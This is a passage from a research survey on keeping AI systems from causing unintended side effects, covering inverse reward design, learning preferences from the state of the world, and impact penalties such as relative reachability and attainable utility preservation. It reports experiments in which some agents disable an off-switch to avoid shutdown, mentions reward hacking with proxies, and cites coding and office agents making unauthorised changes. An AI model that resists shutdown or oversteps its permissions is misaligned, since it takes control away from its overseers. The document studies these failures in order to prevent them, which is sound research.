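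Inference is also harder with labels. The system still looks for a linear reward over the 50 numbers, but it has to explain behaviour that comes from planning with labels, which are not a linear function of those numbers. It has to find weights that reproduce this behaviour and estimate how uncertain those weights are. With raw observations, finding suitable weights is much easier because the proxy is itself linear. The comparison suggests that sorting the world into familiar categories too early can discard evidence that something is unfamiliar.

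No real designer took part in these experiments, and another reviewer asked for a realistic task with a reward obtained from a person. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) partly did this in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, where 30 people used sliders to set reward weights for five grid maps, choosing either one reward for all five or a separate reward for each. The researchers then measured *regret*, the shortfall from the best possible reward, on 100 new maps. Treating the shared reward as evidence produced less regret than following it literally, and combining the separate rewards produced even less. A study with 60 people and a simulated robot arm gave similar results. Averaged across the two studies, separate design reduced regret by 69.8% compared with the usual approach.

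This is good evidence for the inference but not for the caution, because Ratner and colleagues planned with the average of the posterior. The studies also did not test what happens when a designer forgets something, since participants had a path to copy and a fixed set of sliders.

### Which omissions the method covers

Inverse reward design covers cases where the system has a feature but doesn't know its weight. The raw-observation condition extends this to terrain that nobody has named, as long as the terrain changes the measurements in an unfamiliar way. On the egg farm, if a water gauge's reading never changed in training, the system's beliefs about the gauge's weight would stay at the prior, so a sufficiently cautious system would leave the pond alone.

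The method helps less when the only trace of an omitted feature is in people's behaviour. It uses the proxy as its evidence, so it would not take account of the farmer's long ditch around the pond. It also treats any poor fit between the proxy and the candidate rewards as a result of the designer's limited skill, not of a missing feature. Like any other method, it cannot distinguish a living pond from a dead one that looks the same. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, models a robot that receives orders from a person and shows that a robot that leaves out properties the person cares about always has some chance of acting suboptimally.

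Even when the measurements respond to something important, a linear reward may not be able to express its value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of describing terrain by the amounts of red, green and blue in its colour. On their map, the target is yellow, grass is green and lava is red. Pure yellow is the sum of pure red and pure green, so a linear reward must give the target the combined value of lava and grass. If the target is worth 1 and grass is worth −0.2, lava must be worth 1.2. Every candidate that rewards the target and penalises grass scores lava above the target, so planning for the worst candidate does not steer the machine away from lava.

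Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, offer a related method that does not need a list of features. It plans for the worst of all reward functions that have a given correlation r with the proxy, measured over the situations that a reference policy visits. This amounts to maximising

r × (proxy reward) − √(1 − r²) × √(D − (proxy reward)²)

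D measures how far the new policy's pattern of states and actions departs from that of the reference policy. The formula uses a rescaled proxy, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. The reference policy scores zero, so familiar behaviour is again the default. When r is 1, the penalty disappears. When r is 0.3, the proxy has little weight and the penalty is multiplied by 0.95. In situations that the reference policy never visits, the correlation does not limit how bad the true reward might be.

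Liu and colleagues compared this method with a version restricted to linear rewards over known features, testing both under worst-case rewards that used features missing from training, such as a political term in a simulated pandemic. The unrestricted method lost very little performance, while the linear version lost more of its advantage. This supports staying close to familiar situations when the list of features may be incomplete.

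But the system has to recognise that a situation is unfamiliar, and Liu and colleagues use a neural network for this. When the network had too little training, policies kept visiting situations that the reference policy never reached. More training substantially reduced these visits. In two of the five tasks, the network detected no unfamiliar situations, and the researchers could not rule out that it had missed some.

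### Errors the designer repeats

Hadfield-Menell et al. and Ratner et al. both model a designer's mistakes as independent, which means multiplying the evidence from separate rewards. In the grass example, a single proxy makes a weight of −3 about eight times as likely as 0. Five such proxies from five similar maps would raise the odds to nearly 38,000 to 1. That confidence would be unjustified if Alice avoided grass each time because of the same mistaken belief. Hadfield-Menell et al. say that future work should allow for systematic bias. Doing so seems especially important for excluded beings, since a designer who gives no thought to frogs will probably leave them out of every reward she writes.

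*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* raises a more basic objection. Inverse reward design assumes the proxy is correct for the training environment, so it does not prevent side effects the proxy already causes there. *Active Inverse Reward Design* makes a slightly weaker version of this assumption, that the proxy leads to approximately optimal behaviour in training.

Suppose the egg farm's system does list pond animals killed as a feature, and the farmer's proxy led it to drain a living pond during training. Under a candidate reward that ignores the animals, draining scores 5 and leaving the pond scores 4, as before. Under a candidate that counts their deaths, draining scores −15. If the two candidates start out equally likely and β = 1, the posterior odds are more than 100 million to 1 that the animals do not matter. The system would have almost no uncertainty left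 to make it cautious about the next pond, because it has treated the farmer's oversight as a deliberate choice.

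## What can the present state of the world reveal about people's preferences?

Inverse reward design relies on a single piece of evidence, the reward that a designer wrote down. The place where a system works usually contains much more evidence, because people have been arranging it to suit themselves. Shah and colleagues propose inferring what people want from that arrangement. In their running example, a room has a vase in the middle, and Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door but forgets to mention the vase. She has been walking around the room for some time, and the vase is still intact. If she didn't care about it, she would probably have knocked it over by now.

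### An unbroken vase as evidence

Suppose three equally good routes cross the room and one of them breaks the vase. If Alice is indifferent to the vase, she picks a route at random, and the vase survives five trips with probability (2/3)⁵, or about 0.13. If she cares about it, she never takes the route that breaks it, so the vase always survives. An intact vase after five trips favours "she cares" by about 7.6 to 1. A robot that began with even odds should be 88% confident that she cares.

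The strength of this evidence depends on how tempting the damaging route was. The table assumes that an indifferent Alice chooses each route with probability proportional to exp(−length), so she favors shorter routes.

| Vase route compared with the other two | Chance the vase survives five trips if Alice is indifferent | Odds that she cares |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step shorter | 0.014 | 73 to 1 |
| Same length | 0.13 | 7.6 to 1 |
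| 1 step longer | 0.43 | 2.3 to 1 |
| 5 steps longer | 0.98 | 1.02 to 1 |

People leave the clearest evidence of their preferences when they give something up to protect a thing, as with the long ditch around the pond on the egg farm. Inverse reward design could not use the ditch as evidence, but a system that learns from the state of the farm could, as long as its features include something about the pond.

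### Simulating the past

Shah and colleagues call their algorithm *Reward Learning by Simulating the Past*, or RLSP. It assumes that Alice is approximately rational. At time t, in state s, she takes action a with probability

π(a | s, w) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

Here w is the set of weights in her reward function. Q(s, a) is the reward in the current state plus the expected value of V in the next state. V(s) is the logarithm of Σ exp(Q(s, a)) over all actions, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Alice nearly always takes the best action when it is much better than the others, and chooses almost at random when all the actions are about equally good.

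The robot doesn't see any of her actions. It sees only s₀, the state of the room when it starts work. RLSP therefore adds up the probabilities of all the histories τ that could have produced this state:

P(s₀ | w) = Σ P(τ | w)

Each history begins T steps before the present. Its probability is the probability of its starting state multiplied by the probability of each action Alice takes and of each result.

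RLSP then looks for the weights that make the observed state most likely. It uses *gradient ascent*, which means repeatedly adjusting the weights in the direction that raises ln P(s₀ | w) fastest. That direction is an average over histories, in which each history counts in proportion to its probability given s₀ and the current weights. If actions have predictable results, each history contributes

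(feature totals in that history) − (feature totals expected from a person with the current weights)

In a world with chance events, another term corrects for luck.

Alice could have chosen her routes for the five trips in 3⁵ = 243 ways, and 32 of these leave the vase intact. Suppose the only feature is 1 if the vase is broken at the end and 0 otherwise, and its weight starts at 0. The feature is 0 in every history that fits the evidence. A person with a weight of 0 would break the vase with probability 0.87, so the gradient is 0 − 0.87, and RLSP makes the weight negative.

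At a weight of −2, the gradient is still −0.47. It never reaches zero, because a stronger dislike of broken vases always makes an intact one slightly more likely. Shah and colleagues use a bell-shaped prior centred on zero to stop the search. In this example, a standard deviation of 1 stops it at about −0.76. The intact vase is good evidence that Alice dislikes breakage, but the size of the penalty depends heavily on the prior.

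RLSP also returns only one set of weights, so the robot has no measure of uncertainty to guide its caution. Shah and colleagues describe a version that samples from the whole posterior and suggest that it could support risk-averse planning. They did not pursue it because it was slower and noisier in their first tests.

### Five small worlds

Shah and colleagues built five grid worlds in which the specified reward omits part of the true reward. The RLSP robot maximises

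(inferred reward) + λ × (specified reward)

where λ sets how much the assigned task counts. They compared it with three other robots. The literal robot follows the specified reward alone. The second robot pays a *deviation penalty*, which grows with the distance between the current features and those of s₀. The third uses relative reachability, which penalises it for making states harder to reach than if it had done nothing.

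| World | Literal | Deviation penalty | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room with vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Batteries, full task reward | Succeeds | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Succeeds |
| Batteries, partial task reward | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
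| Far-away vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The toy train runs around a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. The robot with the deviation penalty breaks the train immediately, because a broken train stops changing position. RLSP gives the train's position no weight, since a preference about it would not help explain the observed state.

In the apple world, the specified reward is zero everywhere. The basket was empty at the start and now holds two apples, so RLSP infers that Alice wants apples in it, and the robot continues the harvest. Neither penalty could produce this behaviour, because a penalty gives the robot no reason to start anything. Shah and colleagues are not sure that this behaviour is desirable, since a robot might carry out an inferred task instead of the one Alice gave it.

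In the battery world, a train stops unless someone replaces its battery every ten steps. The train is running, and one of the two spare batteries is left. RLSP infers that Alice is willing to use up batteries, and the robot delivers the next one. Both penalties count the used battery as a side effect. In the harder version, where the task reward covers only the purple door, robots with these penalties let the train stop.

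RLSP sometimes behaved well despite inferring the wrong reward weights. In the vase room, it inferred a slight preference for carpets because most paths to Alice's door cross one. In the battery world, it inferred both that Alice likes a running train and that she dislikes batteries, since the two preferences explain the evidence almost equally well. A robot using those weights in a house with no toy train might throw batteries away.

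The robots also had hand-written features and a perfect model of how their worlds worked. RLSP needs the model to separate what Alice did from what would have happened anyway. If a farm system's model didn't include ponds slowly filling with silt, the system could infer from a silty pond that the farmer likes silt.

### Uncertainty about the past

In those tests the robot knew where everything had been at the start. Shah and colleagues also tested it without this knowledge, treating every starting state as equally likely. RLSP then gave broken vases a smaller penalty, because in many of the possible histories Alice never went near the vase. It also gave apples a smaller reward, since the basket might have held one or two from the beginning. The reward it had wrongly given to carpets almost disappeared. The robot still behaved well in all these worlds.

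Assuming the wrong number of steps T was more harmful. If the routes are equally long, an intact vase favours the hypothesis that Alice cares about it by only 1.5 to 1 after one trip, but by more than 3,000 to 1 after twenty. If Alice moved in this morning and the robot assumes she has lived there for a month, it will be far too confident that she cares about the vase.

Shah and colleagues tested what happens when the robot is wrong about T, the number of steps a person acted before the robot arrived. When they set T too low, the robot learned little, because one or two actions fit many goals. When they set it too high, the robot still learned what to avoid but was worse at learning tasks, because it inferred that someone who picked only two apples in 100 steps didn't want apples much. As T became more wrong, performance fell gradually towards that of a robot that follows its stated reward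 literally, so a wrong T did no harm overall compared with that robot. They warn that this may not hold outside grid worlds, since people make long plans and a robot may see only part of one.

Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*, call RLSP highly sensitive to the parameter T and remove that parameter. Their algorithm considers histories of every length and allows the snapshot to come from any point along a person's path, whereas RLSP assumes it comes at the end. It works backwards from the snapshot, so it doesn't waste computation on histories that lead elsewhere. With ten samples for each possible goal, it gave results comparable to those of an earlier method that needed over 300,000.

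Chandra and colleagues tested it on questions such as which word someone was spelling with letter blocks when a fire alarm sent them out of the room. Its answers correlated strongly with the judgements of 200 people. This is good evidence that people make similar inferences, though people can be wrong about what a stranger wanted. The tests covered goals people were actively pursuing, which are easier to recognise than things they were careful to leave alone.

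Real scenes also lose evidence of past events over time. *Time-Reversed Imaging* (2026) describes inferring recent events from a later image as "extremely ill-posed", since an ordinary photograph may fit very different events. Heat left by a person's touch narrows the possibilities, but it fades within seconds or minutes. RLSP doesn't have to identify the true history, because it averages over all the histories that fit the observed state. But if people took no care to protect the vase in many of those histories, an intact vase is weak evidence that they value it.

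### Things people never had reason to protect

In the last of the five worlds, RLSP cannot learn from the intact vase whether Alice cares about it. She starts in the bottom left corner and the vase is nowhere near her path, so it would have survived either way. RLSP therefore gives broken vases a weight close to zero, and the robot breaks the vase on its way to the purple door because its route runs through it.

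Inverse reward design has a similar limit with lava. RLSP learns about vases only if Alice's choices could plausibly have changed how many were broken. The two penalties discourage changes regardless of what people want, so they protect the far-away vase without evidence that anyone cares about it, but they also let the toy train run down.

RLSP did protect the far-away vase when the robot did not know where Alice had started. She might have started at the purple door, and her shortest path from there would have led through the vase. Shah and colleagues present this as a case where uncertainty helps, but it helped because the robot gave weight to paths she never took. The protection came from assuming that every starting state was equally likely, so a more accurate assumption could have removed it.

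The oxygen in the air, which people need but did not put there, is a harder case. A longer or more varied history would eventually have shown whether Alice cared about the vase, but more history might make the inference about oxygen worse. Suppose people can drive or walk to work, driving uses up a little oxygen, and they usually drive. If the system has a feature for oxygen but none for time saved, its best explanation is that people want less oxygen. The deviation penalty would at least favour keeping the oxygen level where it is.

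Shah and colleagues think this limit matters little for household robots but may become important for more capable systems. It applies to much of what people depend on, such as a stable climate, clean groundwater and insects that pollinate crops. People mostly did not arrange these things, and their everyday behaviour often damages them slightly as a by-product of pursuing other things they want.

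Even a state that people did arrange can be misleading. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past*, give the example of Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. RLSP could handle this if its model included the other demands on Bob's time, but a robot that knows only about the room would infer that he doesn't mind the mess. They also note that real environments result from many people acting at once, each limited by what the others do. RLSP attributes everything to one person, so on a farm it would combine the wishes of the owner, the workers and the neighbours into a single reward. The hens' wishes would affect that reward only to the extent that the hens had changed the farm, and caged hens can change very little of it.

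### The conflict with the assigned task

RLSP chooses reward weights that explain why Alice left the world in state s₀, so the inferred reward is usually highest at s₀. A robot that maximised only this reward would often do nothing. But Alice assigned it a task because she wanted something to change, and the value of λ determines how the robot trades off that task against the inferred reward.

Suppose the inferred reward gives 2 points for every step spent at the black door, where Alice ended up, and subtracts 5 for breaking the vase. The assigned reward gives 1 point for every step at the purple door. If λ is below 2, a robot with plenty of time goes to the black door instead of doing its task. If breaking the vase gets the robot to the purple door one step sooner, it gains λ points, which outweighs the penalty when λ is above 5. The robot does what Alice wants only if λ is between 2 and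 5.

Shah and colleagues tuned λ for every method they tested, and they knew the true reward in each world. Lindner and colleagues increased the weight on the inferred reward until the robot's behaviour changed, which works only if one knows that the assigned reward alone leads to bad behaviour. A household robot would have neither kind of knowledge, so the successes in the table show what RLSP can do when λ is well chosen.

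Shah and colleagues also tried using the assigned reward as the prior and updating it on the state of the room, which might seem more principled. This performed about as well as adding the two rewards, or slightly less robustly. They also doubt the reasoning behind it, because this prior treats Alice's own reward as probably close to the one she gave the robot, when the two should differ in a predictable way. They suggest separating the inferred reward into Alice's own task, such as going to the black door, and the things she was careful not to disturb. The robot could then adopt the second part and ignore the first. If several people with different goals had used the room, whatever they all avoided would probably belong to the second part.

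Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources*, argue that a robot should become less certain when two sources of evidence about the reward disagree. Their algorithm simulates behaviour under the reward inferred from each source, mixes the two behaviours in varying proportions, and finds a reward that explains each mixture. This produces a range of candidate rewards between the two originals. They prove that following any candidate is at least as good, by the true reward, as following the worse of the two originals.

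They tested this in a simulated kitchen where one reward favoured cake and the other toast. Both foods require dough, so the right behaviour was to make dough and then wait. The algorithm and a close variant were the least likely of seven methods to let one reward overwhelm the other, although both sometimes did nothing. The guarantee is weak when both sources have the same gap. If neither the farmer's instructions nor the state of the farm reflects any concern for frogs, both rewards and every candidate between them may favour draining the pond.

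### Simulated robots

RLSP has to consider every possible history, which is practical only in very small worlds. Lindner and colleagues developed *Deep RLSP* for simulated robots whose positions and speeds vary continuously. Two neural networks work backwards from the observed state, one proposing the previous action and the other the previous state. After a few steps, the program simulates forwards from the reconstructed starting point, using the current weights. It then raises the weights of features more common in the backward run and lowers the weights of those more common in the forward run. For instance, if the current weights favour breaking vases, the forward run breaks a vase that was intact in the backward run, so the weight on broken vases falls.

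The program also learns its own features by training another network to represent each state as a list of 30 numbers. It does this separately from learning the reward because, with only one observed state and complete freedom to invent features, the easiest reward to find would give 1 to that state and 0 to every other state.

To test this, Lindner and colleagues took a few snapshots of simulated robots that already performed a task well. They compared Deep RLSP with a simpler method that rewards resemblance to the average snapshot and ignores history, and with GAIL, an established imitation method that also received the robots' actions. The table shows average scores over three runs with ten snapshots.

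| Task | Trained on true reward | Deep RLSP | Resemblance | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pendulum | 1,000 | 335 | 3 | 1,000 |
| Run forwards | 13,236 | 6,917 | 6,245 | −296 |
| Run backwards | 13,361 | 7,917 | 12,829 | −283 |
| Hop forwards | 3,363 | 2,998 | 3,103 | 784 |

Deep RLSP reached 52% of the expert score for running forwards and 89% for hopping. The hopping score comes from a version of the test that subtracts points for falling. In the version where a fall ends the attempt, Deep RLSP scored 47 and GAIL scored 813. The pendulum average of 335 has a standard error of 333, which is about what one success and two failures would produce.

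The simple resemblance method matched or beat Deep RLSP on most of these tasks. Lindner and colleagues suggest that a single snapshot of a running robot specifies running very well. Reconstructing the past mattered more when the present state was a poor guide to the goal. In the battery world, the resemblance method inferred that the robot should not use up batteries, while Deep RLSP kept the train going. Deep RLSP also learned to balance a two-legged "cheetah" on its front leg from one snapshot, although the cheetah sometimes fell over. Deep RLSP needed 50 snapshots to copy a jump closely.

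Two of the failures matter for safety. When Lindner and colleagues optimised the learned rewards for balancing and jumping more strongly, the robots behaved worse, with erratic jumps and forward flips. The rewards worked only under light optimisation, as do the incomplete proxies that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study. The backward simulation also accumulated small errors that made it unreliable beyond about ten steps, and most of what people have done to a house or a farm happened much longer ago than that.

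### Homes and code

Some recent household robots learn from both the current arrangement of a home and records of earlier ones. For *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025) asked 72 people to arrange objects in simulated pantries, fridges and other furniture, then tested whether programs could put missing objects where each person had put them. A program given only the current arrangement was right 37% of the time. The best program, which was also given the person's earlier arrangements, was right 59% of the time. Unlike the first, it used a large language model, so the earlier arrangements may explain only part of the gap. In crowded scenes, the program given only the current arrangement did about as well as one that learned from a past arrangement.

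AI agents that write software also learn from what people have left behind. *Precedent or Intent?* (2026) found that a project's existing code overrides the agents' usual habits, and that nearby code has more influence than a pattern repeated elsewhere. The agents therefore preserve bad decisions as well as good ones. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a program that infers a project's unwritten conventions and then searches the code for counterexamples. In one project, several functions handled empty input the same way, but the check showed that not every similar function did. Such a check can establish that a pattern is regular, but RLSP also considers how likely the pattern would be if nobody had cared about it.

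*Precedent or Intent?* found that written rules redirect agents more reliably than new examples do when a project's owners want to depart from past practice. But people forget to write down some of their wishes. In the office tests in *Task Success Is Not Enough*, agents made unauthorised changes most often when the request was ambiguous. They also made them in an average of 8.4% of runs on tasks that contained traps but no ambiguity.

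## How can a penalty measure change without knowing what matters?

RLSP let its robot break the far-away vase because nothing in the room showed that Alice cared about it. An impact penalty doesn't require such evidence, because it penalizes the system for moving the world away from a baseline state. The baseline could be the starting state or, as in the examples below, the state that would exist if the system did nothing.

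*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* gives the general form. At each step, the system receives

(task reward) − β × d(current state; baseline state)

Here d is the deviation measure (how far the current state is from the baseline), and β is the penalty's weight, which other papers call λ. The paper uses two tasks to explain why a penalty is better than a ban on irreversible changes. In one, a robot has to cross a room and can either break a vase on the shortest path or walk around it. In the other, a robot has to make an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. A ban would save the vase but make the omelette impossible. Suppose instead that the penalty is 10 for breaking the vase or the eggs, the detour reduces the reward by 1, and the omelette earns a reward of 50. The robot then walks around the vase but still breaks the eggs.

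Under the penalty, these cases differ only in how much task reward is at stake. On the egg farm, draining the pond scores 5 and leaving it scores 4, so any penalty above 1 saves the pond. If each egg were worth ten times as much, draining would score 95 and leaving would score 58, so the penalty would have to exceed 37 to save the same frogs.

### Counting the states still within reach

A simple deviation measure is *unreachability*, which asks how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. Define the reachability of state y from state x as

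R(x; y) = the highest expected value of γᴺ that any behaviour can achieve

where N is the number of steps the system takes to get from x to y, and γ is a discount factor no greater than 1. Reachability is 1 if the system is already at y and 0 if it can never get there. Unreachability is then

d = 1 − R(current state; baseline state)

If γ is 0.99 and the baseline is ten steps away, reachability is 0.90 and the penalty is 0.10. If γ is 1, the penalty is 0 for any change the system can undo and 1 for any it can't.

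The problem with unreachability as a penalty is that it reaches its maximum after any irreversible change, so a robot that has broken one vase receives no further penalty for breaking another ninety-nine.

In the Box experiment, a box stands between a robot and its goal in a small grid. The shortest path pushes the box down into a corner, where the robot can't get it out. A slightly longer path pushes the box to the right, and the robot can push it back from there. But pushing it back leaves the robot on the other side of the box, so the exact starting state can't be restored on either path. Unreachability therefore gives both paths the maximum penalty, and the robot takes the shorter one. It pushed the box into the corner with every baseline, even at the best of eight penalty weights.

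*Relative reachability* looks at every state the system could have reached from the baseline and asks how much harder each has become to reach:

d = average over all states s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

Suppose a robot can stand on any of five cells and a vase can be whole or broken, giving ten possible states. While the vase is whole, the robot can reach all ten. If the robot breaks it, the five states with a whole vase become unreachable, so with γ = 1 the penalty is 5/10, or 0.5. In the Box experiment, pushing the box into the corner makes every state with the box somewhere else unreachable, while pushing it to the right makes far fewer states unreachable. With this measure, the robot took the careful path and scored close to the maximum.

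This penalty depends entirely on how the system describes the world. If the description had no entry for the vase, it would contain only five states, one for each cell. Breaking the vase would leave all five reachable, so there would be no penalty. A farm system with no entry for pond life would likewise incur no penalty for killing it, unless the system did so by changing something it does record.

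Even that may not be enough. Suppose the system records the water level and can refill a drained pond. With γ = 1, draining the pond incurs no penalty because the system can restore the water, even though it can't restore the frogs. Discounting helps because if refilling takes 100 steps and γ is 0.99, the reachability of a full pond falls to about 0.37, so draining it is penalized.

Relative reachability can also penalize repeated harms unevenly. If a room holds many vases, each either whole or broken, every vase the robot breaks halves the number of states it can still reach. The first broken vase adds 0.5 to the penalty, the second 0.25 and the tenth about 0.001. The penalty is larger for a hundred broken vases than for one, but nearly all of it comes from the first few. It would therefore give a system that had already killed several animals little reason to spare the rest.

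The exact calculation is also impractical outside small grids. A world with 20 yes-or-no properties has over a million states and over a trillion pairs of states. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* suggests using a set of representative states instead, and giving more weight to the states people value most. People could supply those weights through feedback, but the penalty would then depend on knowledge of what matters, which it was meant to avoid.

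### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure change by its effect on what the system could achieve. Their method, *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), gives the system a set of auxiliary reward functions in addition to its task. For each auxiliary reward i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the highest total the system could collect if it took action a in state s and pursued that reward from then on. Write ∅ for doing nothing. The penalty adds up the differences:

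Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The size of these numbers is arbitrary, so AUP divides the penalty by a scaling term, such as the total the system could collect after doing nothing:

AUP reward = (task reward) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Suppose a system that waits could collect 10 under one auxiliary reward and 6 under another. If it drains the pond, it could collect 4 and 8. The differences are 6 and 2, which add up to 8. Dividing by 16, the total it could collect by waiting, gives 0.5. With λ = 0.67, the paper's default, the system loses about a third of a unit of reward for draining the pond.

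Relative reachability is roughly the special case of AUP that has one auxiliary reward for each state, given only for reaching that state, and penalizes only losses. AUP can use far fewer rewards, and they don't have to be chosen with care. In the main experiments, each auxiliary reward gave every state a random number between 0 and 1, and the system still avoided side effects. The hope, as *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) describes it, is that a system that remains able to pursue random goals will also remain able to pursue the correct one, and so will not have large side effects that are bad for that goal.

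In the vase example, a random goal is equally likely to give its highest score to any of the ten states. Breaking the vase makes five of them unreachable, so half of all random goals lose their best state. With five random goals, the chance that at least one loses its best state is 97%. These goals have nothing to do with vases, but the breakage affects them because it removes states the system could have reached. Someone who values the vase loses out for the same reason.

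Five random rewards were enough in a version of the Box experiment. Turner and colleagues argue that if the values of different goals were unrelated, a designer would have to draw an enormous number of goals before finding one that resembled "don't have side effects". The success of only five suggests that actions that damage one goal tend to damage many.

### Losses and gains

Relative reachability penalizes only losses, while AUP penalizes any change in what the system could achieve, including improvements. Penalizing improvements helps discourage a system from disabling its off-switch, even though nobody minds a system becoming better at the correct goal. Suppose people are about to switch a system off. If the system does nothing, it will be shut down and unable to achieve anything, so disabling the switch increases its score on almost every auxiliary goal. A penalty on losses doesn't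 count that increase, but a penalty on all changes penalizes it heavily.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* tested both versions in a world with an off-switch. When the baseline was the state after complete inaction, systems penalized only for losses disabled the switch, while systems penalized for all changes left it alone. But the paper also notes that penalizing gains discourages desirable changes. For example, AUP would penalize a farm system for restoring a dried-out pond, because doing so would give the system new options.

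### Five grids and a larger game

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small grids. Each had a side effect that the task reward ignored, and a system that caused it lost 2 points on a hidden score. One grid had a box that could get stuck in a corner, another had a person pacing across the robot's path, a third had an off-switch, a fourth had a vase that the robot had to rescue from a conveyor belt, and the fifth had a pallet on its way to a person. The table shows which systems achieved the best outcome.

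| System | Box | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| AUP, losses only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP without planning | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP with planning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Relative reachability failed the vase test because of its baseline, and Turner and colleagues expect that it would pass all five tests if it used their baseline and also penalised gains. The results are therefore stronger evidence for particular design choices than for using random goals instead of counting states.

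AUP without planning failed the off-switch test because it looked only one step ahead. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the system stays on, with the experiment's discount factor of 0.996. Disabling the switch now gives that goal a value of 250. Waiting gives it a value of 249, since the system could still disable the switch on its next move, so the penalty for disabling it now is only 1. The planning version works out what would happen if the system kept doing nothing. That leads to shutdown, so the penalty for disabling the switch is about 250. But the planning version had a perfect model of its world, which real systems lack.

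These grids had at most dozens of states, while SafeLife, a computer game based on Conway's Game of Life, has billions. Cells in the game live or die depending on their neighbours, so a small disturbance can spread chaotically. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced the game, said that relative reachability and AUP needed more research before anyone could apply them to such large, changing worlds.

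Turner and colleagues tested the AUP penalty in a game in 2020. An auxiliary reward that gave every state a random number would have been far too hard to learn from, so they had the system wander at random for 100,000 steps and then trained a neural network to compress each view of the game into a single number. That number was the only auxiliary reward. The system spent a million steps learning how much of this reward it could collect from different situations, and then learned its real task with the penalty applied.

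The tasks rewarded the system for building grey patterns or removing red ones, and the reward did not depend on the fragile green patterns nearby. The researchers measured side effects by comparing the green cells at the end with how they would have looked without the system. The table compares AUP with the same learning algorithm trained without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects with AUP | Task reward with AUP |
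|---|---|---|
| Build, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Build, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build, with new yellow cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

A cruder penalty, applied to every cell that differed from its starting value, reduced side effects more than AUP did in two of the tasks where nothing moved by itself. But the system earned less of the task reward under this penalty, and when yellow cells appeared at random, it wandered and usually earned nothing. AUP let the system make changes it could easily undo, such as moving crates.

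Turner and colleagues prove a limit on the charge for such changes. If the system can get from one state to another and back, taking at most k steps each way, the value of any goal scored between 0 and 1 differs between the two states by at most

(1 − γᵏ) / (1 − γ)

With the discount factor of 0.97 used in SafeLife, the limit for five steps is 4.7, when the highest possible value is 33.3.

The auxiliary goal in SafeLife was less arbitrary than the word "random" implies. When the researchers replaced the trained network with a truly random formula for turning views into numbers, side effects fell substantially in only one of the four tasks. Using four or eight auxiliary rewards instead of one also made the results worse. This surprised the researchers because more rewards had helped in the small grids, and they leave the reason open. The green cells were also visible in the images the network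 learned from. The experiments are therefore good evidence that AUP can protect things a system observes but has no reward for protecting, but they do not test whether it can protect things the system can't observe.

### When random goals offer no protection

If a living pond and a dead one look identical to the system, every auxiliary goal gives them the same score, however many goals the designers draw. Relative reachability has the same limit. AUP can also fail when the system does observe the harm.

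One reason AUP can miss harm to others is that it measures the system's own options. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), which proposes training systems to care for others, makes this criticism of AUP and related methods. Suppose a farm system locks a gate that it can unlock again, and the hens on the other side can no longer reach their water. The system can still do almost everything it could do before, so the penalty is very small. The penalty registers a lasting change if the hens die and the system keeps a record of them, but not if they only go thirsty for a day, because everything then returns to how it was.

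The small penalty that the proof guarantees for reversible changes is a strength when the system moves a crate, but it applies equally to pain that leaves no trace. A system that can hurt an animal and then return it to its earlier condition within a few steps receives a small penalty, whatever the animal felt in between. Turner and colleagues add that a system may have distant effects that do not change its auxiliary values at all.

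AUP also gives a system no reason to help anyone. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a story about Sima Guang, who as a boy smashed a large water vat to save a child drowning inside. In the paper's grid, a vat with a person trapped in it stood on the robot's shortest route. A robot with no penalty smashed the vat to get past, and so freed the person, 98.7% of the time. With a penalty that was based on random goals and counted only losses, the robot left the vat intact and the person trapped 99.7% of the time.

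The designers then added a reward for changes in what the trapped person could achieve, using the same random goals but scoring them from the person's position. The robot freed the person 99.8% of the time, and walked around the vats when nobody was trapped. Random goals can therefore stand in for someone else's interests to some extent, even if nobody knows what that person wants. But the designers had to specify that the person's position counted. The robot could also fall into a vat itself, so it had experience of being trapped that it could apply to the person. A frog's interests would be harder to estimate this way, and a being the designers left out would get no such term in the reward.

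### A large change can be harmless

In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) object that the size of a change is a poor guide to whether it is bad. They imagine a system that runs a chemical plant and can choose between several reactions. The system is rewarded for production and penalized for the mass of waste it releases. Some reactions release harmless substances such as oxygen, and others release poison.

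Suppose two reactions each produce 10 units of product. One releases 1 kilogram of poison and the other releases 5 kilograms of oxygen. With a penalty of λ per kilogram, the scores are:

- poison: 10 − λ
- oxygen: 10 − 5λ
- plant switched off: 0

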